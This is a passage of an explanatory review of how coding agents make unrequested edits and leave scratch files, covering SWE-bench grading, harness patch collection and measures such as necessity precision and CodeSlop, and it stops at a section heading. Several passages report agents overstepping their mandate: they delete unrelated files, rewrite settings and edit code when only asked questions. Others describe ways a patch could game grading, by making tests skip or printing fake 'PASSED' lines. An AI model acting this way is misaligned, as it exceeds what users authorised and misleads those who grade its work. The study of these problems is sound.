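# Unrequested edits and leftover scratch files from coding agents

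## How coding agents produce a patch and how tests grade it

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and change code in a software project, one step at a time, until it submits a result. Developers use agents to fix bugs and add features, but the result often includes changes they didn't request. Besides fixing the faulty line, an agent may rewrite a function, check for an input that never arrives, or add a new library. It may also leave a file it wrote for its own use, such as `reproduce_bug.py`, in the project's top folder. The tests for the bug can pass with or without these extras, and the companies that build agents train and grade them mainly on tests.

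The program around the model is called the harness. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) defines it as a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) plus the logic that carries out one attempt at a task. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenHands are examples. The harness sends the model the task, and the model replies with an action, typically a shell command or a file edit. The harness executes the action and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. NVIDIA allows up to 100 alternating model calls and command executions per attempt in training, and up to 500 on benchmarks. The full record of an attempt is called its trajectory.

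### One bug fix from issue to submission

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, follow a small invented bug through such a loop. A user files an issue, which is a written report on the project's page. The function `parse_date`, given an empty string, stops with a `ValueError` where it should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". A developer would fix this by adding two lines. The agent takes seven steps:

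| Step | What the agent does | Role of the step | Trace in the submitted patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the code | Explore | None |
| 2 | Writes a script that triggers the error | Reproduce | None, because of step 7 |
| 3 | Adds a check on the input's type, to test a guess | Probe | The check |
| 4 | Adds a line that logs debugging output | Probe | The log line |
| 5 | Makes the function return `None` | Fix | The fix |
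| 6 | Renames a local variable | Refine | The new name |
| 7 | Deletes the script from step 2 | Clean up | None |

The agent then submits four separate changes, only one of which the issue called for. The example exaggerates a little, because debugging lines almost never remain in the real passing patches that Goel and colleagues traced. It also leaves out that most agents run tests before submitting. In 4,860 of the study's 6,728 successful attempts, the agent at some point ran its own tests and every test passed.

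### Diffs, commits, pull requests and review

Nearly all software projects use git, a program that records every version of their files. A commit is one saved version with a short message attached. A diff, or patch, lists the differences between two versions file by file, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each added one. A few unchanged lines around each change show where it belongs.

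SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* shows a real diff for the mathematics library SymPy. It adds `AttributeError` to a list of errors that a function should catch, around line 508 of one file. To add that one word, the diff replaces the whole line, deleting the version that ends with `ValueError` and adding one that ends with `ValueError, AttributeError`. When a patch creates a file, the diff contains the whole file, with a plus sign on every line.

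Outsiders usually cannot write to a project's main version directly. Instead, they open a pull request, which submits a patch with an explanation. In code review, the project's maintainers read the diff, comment on it, and ask for changes, then merge or reject it. After a merge, everything in the patch becomes part of the project and reaches everyone who downloads it.

People tend to fix ordinary bugs with short patches. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compares the sizes of human fixes for 500 bugs with annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. Fixes estimated at under 15 minutes changed 5 lines on average, and those estimated at 15 minutes to an hour changed 14. These two groups make up about 90% of the set. Even fixes estimated at one to four hours averaged 50 lines.

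### How SWE-bench-style tests grade a patch

Those 500 bugs are SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. Many later coding benchmarks build on SWE-bench's design. It began with 2,294 tasks drawn from pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each pull request had to have an associated issue and change at least one test file. The agent receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the developer's patch or the tests that came with it.

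Two lists of tests decide the outcome. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is applied. In the date example, the test that `parse_date("")` returns `None` belongs on this list. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, which catches a repair to one function that breaks another. According to SWE-bench's *Harness API*, a task is fully resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A patch that passes only some of the fail-to-pass tests and breaks nothing is labeled "partial".

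The grading program starts a fresh container, an isolated copy of the project with all its software installed, and applies the agent's patch there. If git's ordinary command for applying a patch fails, the program tries three looser ones, the last of which tolerates mismatches in the surrounding lines. It then runs the tests with a script, reads the results from the log, compares them with the two lists, and removes the container.

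SWE-bench has closed several loopholes in this procedure. A fail-to-pass test that the runner skips counts as a failure, since otherwise a patch could pass by making every such test skip. A patch could also print fake "PASSED" lines into the log, so the grading program checks the log against the exit status of the test command. The report for each task lists which tests passed and which failed but doesn't count lines or files, so a two-line patch and a two-hundred-line patch that pass the same tests get the same grade.

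An agent's edits to tests also do not affect its grade, as Goel and colleagues point out, because grading on SWE-bench resets the test files. The sample grading script in Terminal Agent's *SWE-Bench Task Design* prints the agent's diff, applies the official new tests for the issue and then runs them. An agent therefore cannot pass by weakening a test, and it gets no credit for writing a good one.

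The reliability of a passing grade depends on the tests. Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developer's own test changes touched, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed. The problem is worse on SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details that the task description never mentioned. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes; human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI's automated pipeline flagged. OpenAI attributes these problems to the fact that people wrote the issues, patches and tests while working things out with each other, often at length, and wrote the tests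 to check one particular change.

### The same tests as a training signal

Reinforcement learning uses these tests to train the model. The model makes several attempts at one task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps of the better attempts more likely. A score that depends only on the final result, here whether the task's tests pass, is called an outcome reward.

NVIDIA describes preliminary runs with 16 tasks per training step and 32 attempts at each task, or 512 attempts per step. After each attempt, a new copy of the task's container runs the tests, and a correct patch earns a reward of 1. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, the training recipe for its model Nemotron 3 Super, uses the same number of tasks and attempts on 512 graphics processors. Each attempt is limited to 200 turns or one hour, and the reward is again all or nothing. vLLM's *Coding-Agent RL*, an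 example set-up for an open-source training system, runs Claude Code eight times per task and grades each diff in a second, clean sandbox, so that nothing else the agent did in the first sandbox can affect the tests.

Suppose three of those eight attempts pass. The average reward is 3/8 = 0.375. In a common version of the method, training compares each attempt with its group's average, so a passing attempt scores 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and a failing one scores 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The size of the patch does not affect these scores. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the three passing attempts and lowers it for the other five. vLLM applies the update to text that the model produced and masks out text that tools returned. The model produced both the edit that fixed the bug and the command that created a scratch script, so both get credit in a passing attempt.

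Much of the appeal of tests is their speed. NVIDIA reports that a training step of 512 attempts takes about 20 minutes at best, and says this is by far the slowest of its training environments. Even so, human reviewers could not realistically read 512 patches in that time. A test suite also gives the same result on the same patch nearly every time.

### How a new file gets into the patch

An agent normally edits files in a working folder instead of writing the patch itself. When it stops, the harness runs a git command to generate a patch from the changes. The exact command affects whether the patch includes scratch files, because git distinguishes files it already tracks from new files that haven't been added.

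*Overview of Tools*, which documents a harness built on the tools of the open-source SWE-agent, shows the code that collects the patch. It runs two commands in the project folder:

`git add -A && git diff --cached`

The first command stages every change in the folder, including edits, deletions and new files, which marks them for inclusion in the next commit. The second prints the difference between the last commit and the staged changes. If the agent in the date example had skipped step 7, its reproduction script would have been an untracked file in the folder. The first command would have staged the script, and the second would have printed all of it as part of the submission, even though the agent never chose to submit it.

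The script stays out of the patch only if the agent deletes it, writes it outside the project (in a temporary folder, for instance), or gives it a name that git is set to ignore in that project.

Other harnesses collect the patch differently. OpenJarvis has its own version of mini-SWE-agent, a compact harness with the shell as its only tool, and takes the patch from plain `git diff` once the model stops calling tools. That command leaves out untracked files, so the patch omits leftover scripts, but it also omits any new source file that the fix needs unless the file was registered with git first. EvalScope has the model submit the diff itself by printing a fixed phrase and then the patch, so the command the model used to make the diff determines what the patch includes. The same agent behaviour can therefore leave a stray file in one harness's patches and none in another's, and a count of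 leftover files partly reflects how the harness collects patches.

Collecting everything is still a reasonable default for a benchmark, because a missing source file makes a correct solution fail, while a stray script rarely changes the result of a test that never calls it.

### The disposable container and the shared repository

In training and on benchmarks, the stray script disappears with the sandbox after grading. NovaSky, which connected its training software to the evaluation framework Harbor, says that for each attempt Harbor starts the sandbox, runs the agent, verifies the result and tears everything down. OpenJarvis calls the working folder disposable. SWE-bench saves each patch in a log folder next to the test output, where a researcher can read it, but nobody builds on the patched project. The next attempt starts from the original files, so a clumsy abstraction or a forgotten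 notes file from the last one never gets in the agent's way.

Whatever people merge into a shared repository stays there, so a reviewer has to read the reproduction script and decide whether it belongs. If it is merged, later developers find it in searches and may have to update it when the code it calls changes. An unnecessary type check in `parse_date` causes more trouble, because the next person to edit the function has to assume that someone had a reason for it. Maintainers consider these problems when they decide on a pull request. In a study by Parker Whitfill and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR, which Goel and colleagues cite, maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

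## What makes an edit unneeded, and how it is measured

A complaint that an agent changed too much can mean three things. The patch may be larger than another patch that fixes the same bug. It may contain parts that could be removed without failing any check, or it may do things the user didn't want. The renamed variable in the date example is excessive in all three senses, but many edits are excessive in only one or two. Researchers have built separate measures for each sense, and some of their studies appear to disagree because they measure different senses.

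### Size compared with a reference patch

The simplest method is to compare a patch with a fix that is known to be small. Real bugs seldom come with such a fix, so Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, made their own bugs. They took 400 short, working Python functions from the benchmark BigCodeBench and damaged each one in one or two places, for instance by changing `<` to `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept a damaged function only if it failed the original tests. Undoing the damage is therefore a known, small fix, and in half of the tasks it changes a single token (a keyword, name, operator or punctuation mark).

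Their measure is excess edit distance. Call the damaged function C, the known repair G and the model's repair M. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. The excess is

E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the damaged function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) = 1/100 = 0.01. A model makes the same replacement but also adds 25 tokens of input checking. Its version has 125 tokens and is 26 edits from the damaged one, so d(M, C) = 26/125 = 0.208, and the excess is 0.208 - 0.01 = 0.198. An excess of zero means the model changed as much code as the known repair, though not necessarily the same code.

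Unneeded edits in real cases can be much larger. One function in the study had an off-by-one error that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation, type conversion and handling of missing values. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests.

Zhu and colleagues checked the measure against human judgment. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, without knowing which model had written them or how they scored. When pairs with a tie or no majority are excluded, most of the developers found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Agreement remains very high after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.897 and 0.939, where 1 is perfect). A companion measure, which counts added branches and nesting,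 matched the developers' judgments in only about 70% of cases.

That is good evidence that developers prefer the smaller of two working repairs, although the sample was small and the developers were acquaintances of the researchers. It doesn't show that the extra code was useless. A separate audit addressed that question more directly. One annotator read 100 passing repairs with high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79, a valid alternative fix in 17, and no clear answer in four. So 17.7% of the clear cases were legitimate but longer fixes. The reference repair isn't always the shortest. When the same researchers trained models to make small edits, 8.5% of the correct repairs on unfamiliar kinds of bug changed fewer tokens than the reference did.

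For bugs in real projects, the usual reference is the developer's patch, which is a much looser standard. Developers often mix other work into a bug fix, which researchers call tangling. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people label each changed line in 3,498 commits from 28 Java projects. They estimate that only 17% to 32% of all changes repaired the bug in the source code. Much of the rest went into tests and documentation. Even within production code (the code that users run), the share was 66% to 87%. An agent's patch can therefore be the same size as the developer's and still include unrelated changes, and a much larger patch may be larger only because the agent wrote more tests.

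### Removal while a check still passes

A removal test needs no reference patch. One takes out part of the agent's patch, runs the tests again and sees whether they still pass. Goel and colleagues turn this into a score called necessity precision. They divide a patch into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines in one file, with a new file counting as one unit. Then they revert each unit on its own. Write O(S) = 1 if the project in state S passes the chosen check and 0 if it fails, and write S ⊖ u for the patched project with unit u reverted. Then

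n(u) = 1 − O(S ⊖ u)

necessity precision = the sum of n(u) over all units ÷ the number of units

A needed unit has n(u) = 1. In the date example, the check is a test that `parse_date("")` returns `None`, and the patch has four units. The test fails if the unit that returns `None` is removed, but still passes if any of the other three (the type check, the renamed variable or the log line) is removed. One of the four units is needed, so the score is 1/4.

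The score depends partly on how the patch divides into units. If the log line were next to the fix, the two would form one needed unit, and the score would rise to 1/3 even though the patch did the same things. If the renamed variable appeared in two places far apart, reverting only one of them would leave a reference to a name that no longer exists, and ordinary dates would stop working. Both edits would then count as needed, and the score would be 3/5. A patch with only one unit scores 1 by definition, and about half of the developer patches in the study have only one. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on patches with several units, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

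Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, apply the same idea to lines. They define "CodeSlop" as the length of the agent's patch minus the length of the shortest working patch that one can make by deleting parts of it:

CodeSlop(AP) = len(AP) − len(AP*)

Here AP is the agent's patch, AP* is its shortest working remainder, and length counts both added and deleted lines. In one example, an agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel by changing 21 lines. Only three were necessary, so the patch contained 18 lines of slop. The three necessary lines happened to match the developer's fix.

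Finding AP* exactly requires trying combinations of deletions, because two parts may be removable only together. The kernel patch has five blocks, which give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but a patch with 20 blocks has more than a million. Practical methods usually stop at a 1-minimal patch, from which no single unit can be removed without failing the check. Necessity precision equals 1 exactly when a patch is 1-minimal. This condition is weak because it misses edits like the two-place rename, whose halves can be removed together but not separately.

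A global minimum is a much stronger standard. It is the smallest patch of any kind that passes the check, including patches nobody has written, and searching for it in a real project is hopeless. A semantic minimum is the smallest change in what the program does. Suppose `parse_date` ends with a line that raises `ValueError` for any text it can't read. Replacing that line with `return None` makes the test pass and is shorter than the developer's two-line fix, but it also changes the result for every mistyped date. The two-line fix changes the result only for an empty string, so it changes behaviour less even though it is longer. Finding a semantic minimum requires a full specification of what the program should do, which few projects have.

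### What the requester wanted

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) bases its measure on what the user would expect, unlike measures of size and removability. The paper calls an agent overeager if, while pursuing the user's goal, it takes surprising and sometimes reckless actions that a reasonable user would not expect. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far the agent exceeded its mandate, and scores the consequences separately. In one scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow. An agent that responds by editing the code has gone too far, even if the edit is a correct two-line improvement that would score well on any measure of size.

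*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats unrequested actions as a problem of authorization, separate from a lack of skill. An agent may competently delete unrelated files or rewrite settings the user never mentioned. In the paper's paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of them when that statement was removed. A benchmark that states the limits therefore doesn't test whether an agent can infer them, as it must with most real requests.

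People also disagree about what belongs to a request. In the production code that Herbold and colleagues studied, fewer than three of the four labelers agreed on 14.3% of the changed lines, mostly because they disagreed about whether a line was part of the fix or unrelated to it. Any measure of intent is subject to a similar margin of disagreement.

### How the check changes the comparison with developers

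A removal test is only as reliable as the check it uses. Goel and colleagues graded developers' own patches for SWE-bench Verified in the same way as the agents' patches. With the task tests as the only check, 434 of the developers' 1,317 code units (33%) were classed as unneeded. The tests probably don't cover everything the developers were trying to do, since it is unlikely that a third of what they wrote had no purpose.

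Goel and colleagues added behavioural probes to check the units that the tests didn't need. For each unit, the model GPT-6.1 Sol read the issue and the difference that removing the unit would make, then wrote short scripts that called the affected code. The scripts ran on the patched project, the same project without the unit, and the developer's version. Under this stricter check, a unit also counts as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. The probes detected a change for all 112 agent units in a control group, which the tests had already shown to be needed.

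Nearly all of the developers' supposedly unneeded code turned out to do something. Of the 432 units probed, 363 changed behaviour, which left only 3% of developer code units as unneeded. Agents' code usually did something too, in 3,151 of 3,559 units, but it matched the developer's behaviour in only 1,263. The comparison between agents and developers then changed sign:

| A unit counts as needed if removing it ... | Developers' average | Agents' average | Agents' lead, in points | Models above / below developers |
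| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fails the task tests | 0.864 | 0.887 | +2.3 | 11 / 3 |
| fails the tests, or undoes behaviour that the developer's patch shares | 0.970 | 0.925 | −4.5 | 0 / 12 |
| fails the tests, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.970 | 0.978 | +0.8 | 14 / 1 |

These are average necessity precisions for code across patches by 18 models. Models without a clear difference are left out of both counts. The developers' average in the top row is higher than one might expect with a third of units unneeded, because many of their patches consist of one unit and score 1.

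The stricter check takes the developer's patch as the standard of what was wanted, so any behaviour the developer added matches automatically. An agent that sensibly handles one more kind of input loses points if the developer left that input alone. The deficit of 4.5 points is therefore weak evidence that agents write more useless code than developers do. It is better evidence that agents add more behaviour that the developer chose not to add, which may matter more to a reviewer.

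The results also depend on which model writes the probes. When two models examined the same 388 units, GPT-6.1 Sol found a change in behaviour in 89% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 in 81%.

The basic measure has some outside support. Goel and colleagues looked at which agent edits fell outside every function the developer touched. A unit's "unneeded" label predicted this fairly well (0.718, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the unit's size didn't predict it (0.478). Nobody has yet tested the labels against human reviewers. The researchers have prepared 80 units for people to judge, but only models have labeled them so far.

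### Four edits that are hard to classify

The measures disagree most clearly on edits like these:

| Edit | Larger than a minimal fix? | Removable under the task tests? | Wanted by the requester? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A guard that no test exercises | Yes | Yes | Depends on the inputs |
| A useful new test | Yes | Yes | Often |
| A refactoring that the fix relies on | Yes | No | Depends on the project |
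| A one-line patch that hides the symptom | No | No | No |

A guard is a check for bad input, like the type check in `parse_date`. If every caller passes text, the check is unneeded. If some of the dates come from a web form or a spreadsheet, it may prevent a crash. The task tests can't distinguish these two cases if they pass in only text. Behavioural probes can show that the guard has an effect, but not that anyone needs it.

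SWE-bench resets test files before grading, so removing a test that an agent added almost never changes the result, and 11,614 of the 11,640 test units were classed as unneeded. Including every kind of unit would lower the agents' average score from 0.887 to 0.472. But when Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, while the project's existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. They therefore score code separately and don't count added tests as over-editing.

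The removal test can miss unnecessary refactoring. Suppose the agent moves the parsing code into a new helper function and puts the fix there. If the helper is removed, `parse_date` calls a function that doesn't exist, and if the new call is removed, the fix never runs. Every unit therefore counts as needed, so necessity precision is 1 and CodeSlop is zero, even if adding two lines to the original code would have been enough. The test can't detect this because it only removes parts of the agent's patch and doesn't look for shorter fixes. Mathai and colleagues accept this limit deliberately, because searching all possible solutions would be infeasible. They also point out that removable code can be clean and that an overcomplicated function may be impossible to remove. Comparing the agent's patch with the developer's would reveal the unnecessary helper.

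Measures of size don't detect the last case. Replacing the error in `parse_date` with `return None` changes one line, leaves nothing to remove, and takes less editing than the developer's fix. The patch also passes if the project has no test for mistyped dates. The program now accepts a bad date silently, and someone will have to trace the resulting failure back from another part of the system.

### The case for a larger diff, and the reply

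That one-line patch is the clearest argument against treating the smallest diff as the best. Another is that the shortest fix for a repeated mistake is sometimes to copy the same check into a third place, when a shared function would be easier to maintain. A strictly minimal patch also leaves out new tests and documentation, which developers commonly include when they fix a bug. Cutting every patch down to what the tests require would also delete a third of the developers' own code units, and most of that third does something.

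Defenders of small diffs can answer part of this by limiting their claim to local repairs. Zhu and colleagues apply their measure only to such repairs and exclude refactoring and new features, where a broad rewrite may be the goal. In a local repair, most of the existing function already works, and the way it is written is evidence of what its author intended. A reviewer has to check every line the agent replaces, including those that were fine. The agent can propose a worthwhile refactoring in a separate pull request, which the maintainers can reject without losing the fix.

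Another answer is to tolerate a little extra. Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, want to discourage models from rewriting whole programs, and don't insist on the absolute minimum. For each bug, they count the lines g in the known fix and find the smallest number m of the model's lines that still repairs the bug. The model gets credit for m lines, up to a limit of g + ε, where ε is a small allowance:

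precision = the sum of min(m, g + ε) over the bugs repaired ÷ all lines the model changed

For a one-line bug, the allowance is two. A three-line fix in which every line is necessary scores 3/3 = 1. A 12-line rewrite with the same three necessary lines scores 3/12 = 0.25. A 12-line rewrite in which all the lines depend on each other also scores 0.25, because the credit stops at three. The limit therefore lowers the score of interdependent rewrites that would pass a removal test.

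These answers are convincing for small bugs with a known fix, where over-editing is easiest to recognize, but less convincing for larger tasks. Under the task tests, developers' own patches have a necessity precision of 0.785 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly add features, and about 0.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. A low score on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore reflect gaps in the tests as much as surplus code. Goel and colleagues so treat the unneeded share as an upper limit on real excess, and recommend reporting it beside a developer baseline graded by the same check.

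## Extra code, refactoring and dependencies in agents' patches

Over-editing is clearest when models repair a single function. In whole projects, agents' patches are about twice as long as developers', but tests account for most of the difference. Excluding tests, the typical agent patch has no more lines of code than the developer's. The unneeded code outside the tests usually changes what the program does.

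### Repairs to single functions

Zhu and colleagues tested models on the 400 damaged functions described above, which average 10 executable lines and have at most 34. Each prompt contained the specification, the damaged code and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The models answered in one reply, without running code. The word "complete" may have encouraged some models to add things, so the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute numbers.

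Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, 81.5% of the repairs passed the tests, and the passing repairs had an average excess edit distance of 0.195. A model would score about that much by adding 25 tokens of input checking to a 100-token function. Models differ widely, though, as this selection shows:

| Model | Repairs that pass, without / with reasoning | Excess without reasoning | Excess with reasoning |
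| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% / 91.2% | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% / 91.2% | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% / 85.8% | 0.129 | 0.145 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% / 76.3% | 0.275 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% / 82.3% | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% / 72.3% | 0.327 | 0.395 |

Reasoning, in which a model works through the problem in writing before it answers, had little effect on most of these models and made GPT-5.4 worse. With reasoning, GPT-5.5's repairs stayed the same size but had more branches and nesting. The choice of model mattered far more, since GPT-5.5's excess was about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7 with or without reasoning.

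Excess editing doesn't consistently fall as models get larger, either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), larger models generally repair more bugs, but the excess of their passing repairs rises from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, whose scores are hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models five attempts each at the off-by-one bug for which GPT-5.4 had added 60 lines. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, and the newest releases did not always insert the fewest.

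Some bugs lead to more rewriting than others. Zhu and colleagues compared bug types using five models and an expanded set of 2,000 damaged functions. Errors in the bounds of a slice (a stretch cut from a list, as in `x[a:b]`) produced the highest average excess, 0.353, followed by list-index errors (0.244), reversed sort orders (0.239) and wrong comparison operators (0.210). The slice figure may be less reliable than the others because the basic set contains only three slice errors among 568.

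Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to ambiguity, since a one-token indexing error can look like a sign that the function handles its input unsafely, and the model then rewrites parts that already worked. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because the models repaired 87.4% of the slice errors, a higher share than for any other kind of error.

### What the extra code in a function does

Of the 8,195 passing repairs in the expanded set, about a third changed no more code than the known fix, while 530 had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted these 530 into kinds, and one repair could belong to several:

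| Kind | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Asked to repair a check on numeric data, GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing, handling for strings and lists, and new plot labels |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Asked to repair a check for empty input, DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote CPU measurements as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
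| Feature accretion | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added scatter points, an extra curve, a legend and a grid to a plot |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a fixed list of stopwords (common words to ignore) as a backup |

Contract drift is probably the most serious kind for users because it changes what the function returns, writes or modifies. A program that reads the CPU log line by line would stop working even though the function still passes its tests. It is also common in fairly small edits. Among repairs with an excess between 0.1 and 0.3, 29.3% showed contract drift, 34.4% showed defensive generalization, and only 11.4% rewrote the data flow.

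GPT-5.5 labeled 530 repairs, 213 of which it had written itself. Excluding those 213, the share of repairs with defensive generalization falls to 53.0% and the share with data-flow rewrites rises to 69.7%. When five models labeled the same 500 repairs, they agreed least about contract drift (a kappa of 0.40), so the share with contract drift is the least certain.

Models also edit code that has nothing wrong with it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents were told to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, and each model made 25 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits in 64% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five attempts, Fable deleted the feature the pull request was meant to add. Fable also changed the most lines, 22 on average.

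Five pull requests are a small sample, and an instruction to fix something implies that something is broken. This framing seems to matter, since the same three models left the code alone in all 75 attempts when an automatic checker reported no problems.

### Patch size in whole projects

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared passing patches from 28 systems on the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches for the same tasks. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median increase was 121.78% in lines changed, or 2.2 times as many, and 13% in files edited.

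Goel and colleagues found almost the same ratio with 18 newer models, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Counting fewer kinds of lines made the difference disappear:

| Lines counted | Median model, relative to developers | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All lines | 2.33 | 0.94 to 5.10 |
| Lines outside test files | 1.09 | 0.79 to 2.03 |
| Lines of code only | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.36 |

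The comparison in the first row is uneven because the ratio counts everything the agents changed but only the developer's fix. SWE-bench stores the developer's tests separately, and 60% of the lines that agents changed were in test files. Much of the remaining difference is documentation. So agents can write patches more than twice as long as the reference while changing slightly less non-test code.

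Averaging also affects Luo and colleagues' figures, because they average the ratios for individual tasks, which gives short fixes a lot of weight. Suppose a developer fixes one bug by changing 2 lines and another by changing 50, and an agent changes 6 and 50. The ratios are 3 and 1, which average 2, or 100% more than the developer. But the agent changed 56 lines in total and the developer changed 52, a difference of only 8%. For code, Goel and colleagues divide the totals instead, and they report that the median ratio for a single task is exactly 1.00.

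Test files and scripts don't explain all of the excess patch size on the 2025 leaderboard. Luo and colleagues checked by hand which patches contained them. In the four systems whose patches were more than 1,000% larger than developers', between 79% and 100% of the passing patches contained such files, a larger share than in any other system. But five systems' patches contained none and were still 18% to 98% larger than developers'. Averaging probably accounts for some of that difference, and extra production code for some of the rest.

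Luo and colleagues also looked for system features associated with larger patches. Systems that repeatedly revise a patch changed 406% more lines than developers did, while the others changed 96% more. The 12 systems that solved the most tasks changed 223% more lines than developers, and the bottom 12 changed 118% more. The groups overlap heavily, and the systems also use different models, so these figures don't show that repeated revision causes larger patches.

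By contrast, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, a 2026 study of pull requests on GitHub, finds that agents' pull requests tend to be smaller and more localized than people's. Copilot, Cursor and Devin make consistently small changes, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex vary more. The overall difference in changed lines is small, and it may be because people give agents smaller jobs. Benchmarks avoid that problem by comparing patches for the same issue.

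### Unneeded code in whole projects

On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch are unneeded, judged by the task tests. Pooling the units from all patches gives one-unit patches less weight and raises the share to about a quarter (3,987 of about 15,200), compared with a third for developers.

Behavioural probes of 3,559 of these units found that 89% affect behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an exception on inputs close to those in the issue. For 1,586 units, the developer's version behaved like the agent's patch with the unit removed, and Goel and colleagues class these as unrequested changes in behaviour. Only 408 units had no effect that the probes could detect, and these were redundant guards or duplicate checks. A reviewer therefore can't assume that code the tests don't need is harmless.

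Code makes up a larger share of agents' extra edits (unneeded units plus all test edits) on longer tasks. On DeepSWE, where most tasks add a feature and patches contain about six times as many units, the share is 58%, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. The average necessity precision for code falls to 0.797, so about a fifth of an average patch's code units are unneeded. Developers' patches score slightly lower, at 0.785. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two models tested used fewer code units than developers, about 9 per task compared with 12.

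Differences between models are larger than the average difference between agents and developers. These are some of the results, all with the task tests as the check:

| Author of the patch | SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved | Code lines, relative to developers | Necessity precision for code, SWE-bench Verified | Necessity precision for code, DeepSWE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.74 | 0.946 | 0.798 |
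| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.72 | 0.929 | 0.821 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.86 | 0.922 | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.82 | 0.900 | 0.790 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 0.84 | 0.887 | 0.767 |
| Developers | n/a | 1.00 | 0.864 | 0.785 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 1.36 | 0.789 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 1.32 | 0.765 | 0.748 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solve almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded code units per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's resolve rate is practically unrelated to its necessity precision (rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE the correlation is −0.59, so models that solve more tasks there tend to leave more unneeded code.

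Goel and colleagues compared three models' patches from Claude Code with the same models' patches from Copilot CLI, and necessity precision changed by at most 0.016 between the two harnesses. This suggests that the tendency to add unnecessary code depends mainly on the model rather than the harness, at least for production code.

These results are much milder than those for single functions, partly because a developer's patch is a looser standard than a fix of one or two tokens. The models also differ. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 over-edit heavily in single functions, while GPT-5.6 Luna has the highest necessity precision of the 18 models.

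The removal test misses refactoring that the fix relies on, and it can also miss data-flow rewrites, the second most common kind of excess in single functions. Large rewrites would show up in counts of changed lines, though, and the median of 0.86 suggests that they don't dominate agents' patches to whole projects.

### Refactoring mixed into a fix

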